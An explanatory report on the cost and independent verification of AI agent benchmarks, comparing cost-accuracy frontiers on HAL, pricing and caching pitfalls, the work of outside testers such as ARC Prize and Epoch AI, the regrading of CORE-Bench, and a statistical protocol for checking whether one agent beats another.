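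The random mixture of two existing agents is a minimum standard, even though few people would choose an agent by tossing a coin. If an agent can't beat the mixture, a customer could do better on average with the two existing agents and no engineering. Escalation, which sends only the harder questions to the better model, may do better still.

One new agent can change much of the frontier. HAL's home page now ranks Claude Sonnet 4.5 first on GAIA, with 74.5% accuracy for $178.20, or about $1.45 per correct answer. Sonnet 4.5 is more accurate than Opus 4 and costs about a quarter as much, so Opus 4 is no longer on the frontier.

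Claude 3.7 Sonnet is cheaper than Sonnet 4.5, but it also falls off the cost-performance frontier. For the same $122.49, a mixture of o4-mini at low effort and Sonnet 4.5 would be expected to score 65.9%, compared with 64.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each score comes from a single run, so the difference is small enough to be luck.

### HAL's results across nine benchmarks

Higher spending does not reliably improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues found that the most expensive model they tested was on the cost-accuracy frontier for only one of HAL's nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models tested were on the frontier for a given benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest model per token, was on the frontier most often, for seven of the nine benchmarks, partly because a very cheap agent can be on it even with a low score.

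Some agents with similar accuracy had very different costs:

| Benchmark | Cheaper agent | More expensive agent | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | GPT-5 with SeeAct: 42.3%, $171 | Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use: 40.0%, $1,577 | 9 |
| ScienceAgentBench | o4-mini, low effort: 27.4%, $3.95 | Claude Opus 4.1: 27.4%, $33.37 | 8 |
| SciCode | o4-mini, low effort, without tools: 9.2%, $1.74 | o3 with tools: 9.2%, $111.11 | 64 |

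On Online Mind2Web, the agent that cost nine times as much scored two points lower. On SciCode, the two agents compared each solved only six of 65 problems, which is too few to show that they are equally good. But a 64-fold difference in cost is hard to justify without clear evidence of better results.

Paying for longer reasoning also didn't reliably improve scores. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the same model in the same harness did no better at a higher reasoning setting than at a lower one. This doesn't mean that reasoning usually does harm, because the 21 include ties and most of the scores come from single runs. The settings were also modest, and OpenRouter's experiments with longer searches showed that larger budgets can help a great deal on other tasks.

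Models that used more tokens tended to be more accurate on six of the nine benchmarks. A buyer therefore can't assume that extra computation is either wasted or worthwhile, and has to test it on the kind of task they care about.

A better harness can raise accuracy and lower cost at the same time. On GAIA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 30.9% with the HF Open Deep Research harness and 74.5% with the generalist harness, but the lower-scoring run cost $451.84, about two and a half times as much as the other. On CORE-Bench Hard, HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* gives a cost of $168.99 with the CORE-Agent harness. With Claude Code, the model's score nearly doubled and the cost was $87.16.

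### Dollars, tokens, time and fees

All of these comparisons use dollars, which is what a buyer wants to know. Other measures can put the same agents in a different order:

| Measure | Best for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | Choosing an agent to buy now | Prices change and differ between providers |
| Tokens | Recalculating costs later | A token costs far more with some models than others |
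| Time | Work with a deadline | It depends on server load and on how the test was run |
| Tool fees | Agents that search or rent computers heavily | The cost of the model itself |

Token counts and dollar costs can rank models differently. According to the published version of the HAL paper by Kapoor and colleagues, Opus 4 generated fewer output tokens than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GAIA (1.20 million versus 1.55 million), but its run cost more than five times as much. The main reason is its higher price per token. HAL lists Opus 4.1, the next version, at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, five times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's prices. Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for tokens on three of the eight benchmarks where HAL tested it, but on the frontier for dollars on only one.

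Output tokens also make up the smaller part of the bill. If Opus 4 was priced the same as Opus 4.1, its 1.20 million output tokens cost about $90 of the $665.89. Most of the rest would be input, because the harness resends the accumulated text at every step and the provider charges for it each time.

Counting only output tokens can therefore mislead. At high effort, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many output tokens on GAIA as it did without extended reasoning, but the run cost slightly less ($122.49 instead of $130.68), presumably because it took fewer steps and so reread less. Arena, which tracks agents on tasks its users bring, offers a frontier based on output tokens per task. This is a reasonable measure of how concisely models work, but it doesn't rank them by price.

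Other technical proxies for cost have similar problems. In 2024, Mistral promoted a model with a chart that used active parameters (the parameters a model uses to process each token) as a stand-in for cost. Mistral's older Mixtral 8x7B had about as many active parameters as Meta's Llama 2 13B but cost twice as much on one hosting service.

A fast agent isn't necessarily cheap. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) draws separate frontiers for cost and time. DR Tulu and OpenAI's o4-mini deep-research model are only on the cost frontier, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is only on the time frontier. The time frontier is for the study's "clean-room" condition, so different test conditions may explain part of the difference between the frontiers.

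Timing agents fairly is difficult. HAL runs hundreds of tasks in parallel, which saves weeks but can slow individual agents when a provider limits requests. Its developers consider the resulting times unreliable and plan to measure small samples by running one task at a time.

HAL calculates costs from logged model calls and token prices. Its generalist agent searches Google through SerpApi, a paid service, so the published costs probably leave out search fees. Search fees matter most for cheap models. If every question took ten searches at an assumed one cent each, the fees would add $16.50 to each GAIA run. Gemini 2.0 Flash's total would roughly triple, from $7.80 to $24.30, while Opus 4's would rise by about 2%.

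### When the same run has two prices

The HAL paper lists the cost of DeepSeek V3's GAIA run as $29.27. Princeton University's web page lists the same accuracy but a cost of $4.97. The other three DeepSeek runs also have the same accuracies in both tables but much lower costs on the web page, so the tables evidently use different token prices for the same runs.

DeepSeek V3 is off the frontier at a cost of $29.27 but joins it at $4.97, even though the agent itself is unchanged. Gemini 2.0 Flash, also unchanged, then drops off because it costs more than DeepSeek V3 and scores lower.

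Prices also change. HAL's are from September 24, 2025, when o3 cost 80% less than it had at release. Anthropic later priced Opus 4.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a third of what it charged for Opus 4.1. If a developer compares its new agent's cost at today's prices with a rival's cost from last year, part of the new agent's apparent efficiency may come from a price cut that the rival's customers also get.

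Caching can make the price a user pays lower than the listed price. Many providers charge less for input they have recently processed, and agents send the same text repeatedly. HAL's figures for SWE-Agent are calculated with every token at full price, so they overstate what a user would pay. The size of the error depends on how much of each agent's input is repeated.

Subscriptions have no fixed price per task. Suppose a research product costs $100 a month. Someone who gives it 50 tasks that month pays $2 for each, while someone who gives it 1,000 pays 10 cents. The developer may also be charging less than the product costs to run to attract customers, and could later raise the price or tighten the limits. Comparing the 10 cents with the cost of a task on a rival product billed at full price per token would be misleading. A tester can instead report the plan, its price on that date, and how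 many tasks it allows.

**Failed attempts** should count toward the total cost. On *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, failed runs cost 20% to 54% more than successful ones, often because the agent kept trying for a long time before giving up. For example, an agent that solved 60% of its tasks, at $1.00 per success and $1.54 per failure, would cost about $1.22 per task and $2.03 per correct answer. Failures would account for slightly more than half of the total.

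The total should also cover attempts that the final score leaves out. A score from a vote of 64 attempts costs about 64 times as much as a score from one attempt. OpenAI reported that such a vote raised deep research's GAIA score by about 5 points, and readers should know roughly what those points would cost. If a developer runs a benchmark five times and publishes the best run, the cost of that run reflects what a customer would pay for a typical attempt, but not what the developer spent to get the published score.

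Benchmark costs can also differ from costs in ordinary use. NovelQA tests models on questions about whole novels and asks all the questions about a novel at once, so a model that reads the entire text processes it only once. On that benchmark, looking up relevant passages costs half as much as reading the whole novel. But readers usually ask one question at a time, and then looking up passages costs less than a twentieth as much, with about the same accuracy. A company relying on the benchmark's costs would greatly underestimate the savings from looking up passages.

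Spending more on development can reduce the cost of each task later. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) searched for prompts that were both accurate and short, using questions that require several Wikipedia pages to answer. With GPT-3.5, this cut the running cost by 53% at similar accuracy, and the savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 tasks. A developer's one-time costs therefore matter much less to a company with millions of tasks than to one with a few hundred.

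### What a cost report needs

A reader can correct for most of these problems if the developer publishes the agent's raw usage and not just a total in dollars. For each model the agent uses,

cost = new input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price,

and the total adds tool and computer fees. Output includes any reasoning tokens that the provider charges for. With the token counts, the number of paid searches and a dated price list, anyone can recalculate the cost at today's prices or with a different provider. HAL's GAIA page already lets readers change the token prices and see the effect on the frontier.

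Reported usage has to cover every attempt and identify the failures, reruns and votes. Usage for each task is better than a single total because it shows whether an agent is expensive on every task or a few hopeless ones account for most of the cost. Time needs its own entry, with a note on whether the tasks ran in parallel.

### When the best result matters more than its price

There is a good case for sometimes ignoring dollar costs. "AI Agents That Matter", the 2024 paper that called for cost controls, distinguishes a scientific question (which changes improve a model) from a buyer's question (which system to use). Dollar costs suit the buyer's question but can distort the scientific one, because they change over time and favor companies that can run models cheaply at scale. Researchers studying models therefore often control for the amount of computation instead.

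Safety testers should give an agent a generous budget and look for the best result it can get. If an agent can carry out a dangerous cyberattack for $5,000, testers who stop it at $50 may wrongly conclude that it can't. A determined attacker could afford $5,000, and an 80% price cut like o3's would reduce that to $1,000. A generous budget also suits a scientist who needs one difficult problem solved and would pay a thousand times the usual price.

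But cost is still worth recording in these cases. Far more people can afford an attack that costs $50 than one that costs $5,000, and HAL's developers say safety researchers could use HAL to learn, among other things, how much such threats cost. Without a record of spending, nobody can tell whether this year's agent did better because of a better model or a bigger budget.

A claim that one agent is better "at any cost" requires testing both agents at several budgets, up to the point where extra money stops improving their scores. If agent A scores 70% with $1,000 and agent B scores 65% with $100, B might overtake A if it also had $1,000. If the scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, the comparison holds only up to that budget.

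## Who reruns agent benchmarks independently, and what can they establish?

Outsiders who check an agent's score face the same costs as its developer, usually with much less money. Five groups that run agent benchmarks anyway have published enough about their methods to compare, for example in Princeton University's *HAL* and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*:

| Tester | Who chooses the harness | Who pays | Private answers? | What it publishes |
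|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL | Princeton's team, or whoever submits an agent | Foundations and Princeton, with credits from OpenAI and Google | Not on GAIA, where it uses the public questions | Scores, costs and encrypted traces |
| ARC Prize | ARC Prize, which has two labeled harnesses | Donors, including AI companies | Yes, for verified scores | Scores, costs, test code and replays of games |
| Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis | The company, which also sells custom benchmarking | In five of the nine tests in its main index | Scores and a detailed method |
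| Epoch AI | Epoch AI for its own runs, other people for scores it collects | Donors | Depends on the benchmark | Reusable data and test settings |
| Open Agent Leaderboard | Each entry brings its own | The project for its own runs, submitters for theirs | It has no private set of its own | Scores, costs, traces and code |

Several of these testers get money or free computing from the industry they test. Credits like the ones OpenAI and Google gave HAL are probably more likely to affect which models a tester can afford to include than how those models score. Readers should still know about them, and the testers publicly disclosed all the credits and donations in the table.

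### What "verified" means

On Princeton University's HAL leaderboards, a tick in the "Verified" column means that the HAL team has reproduced the result. All 23 entries in the GAIA table and all 49 on the *CORE-Bench Hard* page have a tick. But 70 of these 72 entries list only one run, so the tick doesn't mean that the team averaged several runs. It also adds little when the team ran the agent itself. It means more for the Claude Code entries on CORE-Bench, which Nicholas Carlini submitted and the team then confirmed.

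A single run can miss variation in an agent's score and cost. DeepSeek R1, one of the two entries with a second run, solved two of the 45 CORE-Bench tasks in one run and four in the other, and the two runs cost about $35 and $128.

ARC Prize controls its tasks much more tightly. It tests leading models on unpublished games and requires every model provider to agree not to keep the data. It still calls these games "semi-private", because sending them to another company's computers could leak them over time. It also turns off web search during tests, since an agent's searches could reveal the tasks.

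ARC Prize chooses which models to test, so a developer can't get a verified score just by asking. A commercial service must earn more than $10 million a month to qualify, on the theory that a large customer base discourages a developer from tuning its model to one benchmark. Smaller teams have to publish their whole system and make it run from a single notebook in under 12 hours, which leaves almost no route to verification for a small company that wants to keep its agent's code secret. ARC Prize then compares the published system's scores on public and semi-private tasks. It accepts the result only if the gap is within 3 points on ARC-AGI-2, or within a rather loose 15 points on ARC-AGI-3.

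ARC Prize announced donations from five AI companies when it launched the program. Its policy gives donors no early access to private tasks and no influence over results, and staff with a financial interest in a company must stay out of decisions about that company. An academic panel reviews the policy but not individual results.

The policy also caps spending at $10,000 per run, but ARC Prize evidently didn't apply that cap to GPT-6 Astra. It lists twelve runs of the model on the semi-private games, and the cheapest cost $17,332. Together the runs cost about $358,500 at list prices, nine times as much as HAL's main study, yet they include only one run for each combination of harness and reasoning setting.

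Artificial Analysis ranks models with an index of nine tests covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. None is a web-research benchmark like BrowseComp, so a high rank is only indirect evidence about deep research. The company repeats some tests three or five times, but it runs tests making up 45% of the index's weight only once. Tests with private material make up 60% of the weight. Keeping that material private protects the tests from leaks, but it also means that outsiders have to trust the company's grading. The company describes itself as independent and also offers custom benchmarking and advisory services, so its customers could include companies it ranks.

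Epoch AI's site includes results from benchmarks it runs itself, using a test runner called Inspect and the same documented settings for every model, and results taken from official leaderboards or primary sources. Only the first kind are independent reruns by Epoch AI, so readers should check where a score came from before counting it as a second opinion. Epoch AI is also unusually well funded for an outside tester. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving gave it $600,000 for computing in July 2026 alone.

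*The Open Agent Leaderboard* comes closest to testing what a customer would use, since each entry names both a model and a version of the agent software. Its team does not tune agents for particular benchmarks, so its scores can be lower than those developers publish. However, anyone can propose new results for the dataset, and a developer's submission is self-reported even if it uses the shared protocol.

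### Rebuilding an agent instead of rerunning it

These testers can rerun only the agents they have access to. OpenAI did not disclose most details of deep research's harness, so in February 2025 Hugging Face built its own system, Open Deep Research, in about a day and tested that instead. It scored 55.15% on GAIA's public questions (91 out of 165), compared with 67.36% for OpenAI's deep research.

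Hugging Face's agent, Open Deep Research, writes its actions as short programs. For example, it can write one loop to look up passenger figures for five railway stations. Many other agents write each request separately in JSON, a structured format. Hugging Face borrowed its agent's simple text-only browser and file-reading tool from Magentic-One, an open agent from Microsoft Research that had scored about 46%. When the team switched the same setup from programs to JSON, Open Deep Research's score fell to 33%.

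That design choice made a 22-point difference, nearly twice the gap between Hugging Face and OpenAI. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had trained a version of o3 specifically for web tasks, while Hugging Face used existing models. Hugging Face suspected that OpenAI's better browser partly explained the gap.

Hugging Face would have needed OpenAI's agent to check the 67% directly, so its own 55% can't confirm or refute that figure. It did make the 67% more believable, because a small team had scored 55% in a day with tools that anyone could inspect.

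Some people also had trouble running the agent, even though its code was public. In the comments on Hugging Face's post, several people reported that the online demo failed because the agent had collected more text than its model could accept, in one case about 710,000 tokens against a limit of 128,000. Others asked for instructions after getting errors when they tried to run the code themselves.

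### How a rerun can go wrong

Even a tester with access to the right agent may test something slightly different, because a provider can change the model behind a name. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a reseller such as OpenRouter could also, by default, supply the same open model at different levels of numerical precision under one name. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run but can change its answers.

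Interfaces also change. When OpenAI removed one setting from o3 and o4-mini, several HAL harnesses stopped working. The software HAL used to reach different providers didn't support GPT-5's reasoning at first.

Some faults are harder to notice than a crash. Epoch AI found one when it tested gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort. The setting for reasoning effort was lost when requests went through OpenRouter to Amazon's service, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Someone who tested only the highest level would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The choice of interface can affect scores as much as a bug can. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one that many testers use.

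These faults seem to affect new models most. Epoch AI found that providers were noticeably worse at running GLM-4.6, which was then new, than an established model such as Qwen3. But testers want to publish results for a new model as soon as it comes out. Most of these faults lower scores, so an unexpectedly low independent score in a model's first weeks may be due more to problems with the connection to the model than to the model's ability.

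### How CORE-Bench came to be solved

Even a working harness can understate a new model's ability. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published papers from their code and data, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% with Claude Code but 42% with CORE-Agent. Carlini pointed out the gap about a week after HAL published the CORE-Agent score.

The 42% accurately measured the model's performance in that harness. HAL's leaderboard lists 42.22% for the model at both its default and high reasoning settings, so a second run with CORE-Agent would probably have confirmed the result. Carlini had to change the harness to discover that it was lowering the model's score, because repeating the same test can't reveal this.

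Carlini also found mistakes in the grading. When HAL's team built the benchmark, it ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a statistical range around the results. If all three results were identical, the range had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Other tasks were vague enough that an agent could reasonably interpret them differently and get no credit.

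According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team regraded eight tasks as correct. It also removed a ninth, which nobody could complete any more because the paper's dataset had disappeared from the web. The score rose to 95%, with two failures left, and HAL declared the benchmark solved. (The numbers are off by one. The original 78% is 35 of 45 tasks, and adding eight would give 43 of 44, not 42.)

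Nobody noticed these mistakes earlier because the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks when the benchmark was new. A few wrongly rejected answers matter much more once an agent gets nearly everything right, so testers should read the remaining failures by hand before they conclude that an agent can't do those tasks.

HAL's team had also held back a second set of papers to use once an agent passed 80%. Results on that set are a better test of whether the 95% holds for other papers. Even then, "solved" applies to a somewhat simplified version of the task, because the benchmark excludes code that takes more than 45 minutes to run and its questions cover only some of each paper's results.

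The HAL team deserves credit for correcting its score quickly. It had made its test runner public, took an outsider's objection seriously, and confirmed the new results in three days. But for about a week, a respected independent leaderboard listed a score for Opus 4.5 that was little more than half of what the model could achieve, and anyone who had used it to dismiss a higher score from Anthropic would have been wrong.

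### What reruns cost

HAL's main study cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt, and ran nearly every agent only once. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running the whole study eight times would cost about $320,000. This estimate only multiplies the original cost by eight, and discounts for repeated input could reduce it.

The cost of a rerun depends heavily on the agent and the benchmark. One run through GAIA's public questions cost HAL between $7.80 and about $2,830, and the most expensive agent answered only 28.5% correctly. PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 per run including grading. OpenAI created a version that doesn't run the agents' code, partly because many groups couldn't afford the full one.

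Hugging Face argues that money, more than technical skill, now limits what academics, government safety institutes and journalists can test. If so, the companies that build the most expensive agents may be the only ones able to test them thoroughly. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* describes the same problem for startups and academic labs that want to reproduce developers' results with reasoning models.

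Testers can cut the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 by using only tasks of medium difficulty, which between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This largely preserves the ranking and would, at best, reduce the $320,000 to about $91,000. For older benchmarks in which a model just answers questions, similar methods can cut costs a hundredfold. The selected tasks produce different scores from the full set, so a tester who uses them can check whether one agent beats another but not whether an agent really scored 73%.

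Publishing complete traces in a common format would also help, because a second team could study them and spend its own money on new tests. But a team that only reanalyzes someone else's traces recomputes the score without rerunning the agent. Hugging Face cites a reproduction of HAL's costs by Ndzomga, which may not be fully independent because Ndzomga is also one of HAL's authors.

### A protocol for checking whether A beats B

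Checking one claim is much cheaper than filling a leaderboard. Suppose a developer announces that its agent A scored 73% on GAIA's public questions and a rival's agent B scored 67%. An outsider who can use both agents could proceed like this:

1. Decide whether the claim is about products or models. Here it is about two products, so each agent keeps its own harness. For a claim about models, the tester would run both models in at least two harnesses.
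2. Fix every version that can be fixed, including the models, reasoning settings, harnesses, tools, blocked sites and grader. If a product hides these details, record its name, mode and subscription plan, and finish the test within a few days.
3. Try both agents on ten practice questions that are not in the test, and read the traces. Look for empty or shortened replies, and check that a higher reasoning setting actually produces more reasoning.
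4. Reproduce a score that nobody disputes, such as agent B's result on another benchmark. If B falls far short of it, the setup may be handicapping B, and a win for A would mean little.
5. Before the real test, write down the number of runs, the time and money limits, the rule for errors and the decision rule. In this example, each agent gets three runs, a timeout counts as a failure, and the tester retries a question up to three times after a provider error.
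6. Give both agents each question at about the same time and from the same place. Save the answers, traces and costs.
7. Grade every answer with the same program. Then read the traces for questions that only one agent solved, and look for copied answers and faults in the harness.
8. Calculate the lead and its margin of error, and apply the decision rule.

For the last step, the tester counts how many more times A solved each question than B did. Invented results for the 165 questions might look like this:

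| A's successes minus B's, out of three runs | Questions |
|---|---|
| +3 | 12 |
| +2 | 10 |
| +1 | 18 |
| 0 | 97 |
| −1 | 14 |
| −2 | 8 |
| −3 | 6 |

A has 26 more successes than B overall. Each agent made 495 attempts, so A's lead is 26 / 495, or 5.3 points. To find the margin of error, divide each question's difference by three, so that it runs from −1 to 1, and take the standard deviation of the 165 results. It is 0.421, which gives

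95% margin = 1.96 × 0.421 / √165 = 0.064, or 6.4 points.

The lead is therefore between −1.2 and 11.7 points. This calculation groups the three runs of each question, so it doesn't count them as three separate questions.

The rerun could be counted as supporting the claim if the whole range is above zero, contradicting it if the whole range is below zero, and inconclusive otherwise. By this rule, the result is inconclusive. The measured lead is close to the developer's six points, but two equally good agents could also have produced it.

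The tester could then add more questions of the same kind. With 660 questions and the same pattern of results, the margin would halve to 3.2 points, the range would be 2.0 to 8.5, and the rerun would support the claim. The written plan should also include the rule for adding questions, because a tester who keeps adding them until A wins will eventually find a lead by luck.

Three runs each of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high effort and o4-mini at low effort would cost about $590 for 165 questions and about $2,350 for 660, based on the costs HAL recorded on GAIA. A university group could afford that, but writing and checking 495 new questions would take far more work than running the agents on them.

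### If the rerun fails

Suppose instead that A scores 60% in the rerun, B scores 67%, and the whole range for A's score minus B's is below zero. This is good evidence that A did not outperform B as the tester ran them on those days. A customer who plans to use the agents in the same way should take it seriously, even if the developer claimed otherwise.

It would not show that the developer lied, or even that the original 73% was wrong, because the product or the web might have changed since, or the tester might have missed a setting that A needs.

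The tester can narrow down the cause by regrading the original answers, if the developer saved them. A score of 73% would rule out a simple scoring error. The tester can then compare the old and new traces on questions that A used to solve. If A now gets error messages where it once got web pages, the problem is probably access. If it reads the same pages but reaches worse conclusions, a change in the model or its settings is more likely.

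The developer should also get a limited chance to point out mistakes in the setup. If the tester adjusts A's settings after every complaint and reruns the test until A wins, the final score has the same flaw as the best of a developer's five runs. ARC Prize tells providers that its tests are not a tool for improving their models, for much the same reason. A fair compromise is for the tester to allow one round of corrections for both agents and publish the results from before and after.

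Sometimes the developer has kept no traces or won't say which version it tested. Then nobody can tell whether the rerun used the same agent, so the tester can't call the original score false. The tester can still report that the claim is unconfirmed and that the agent now on sale did worse in the rerun.
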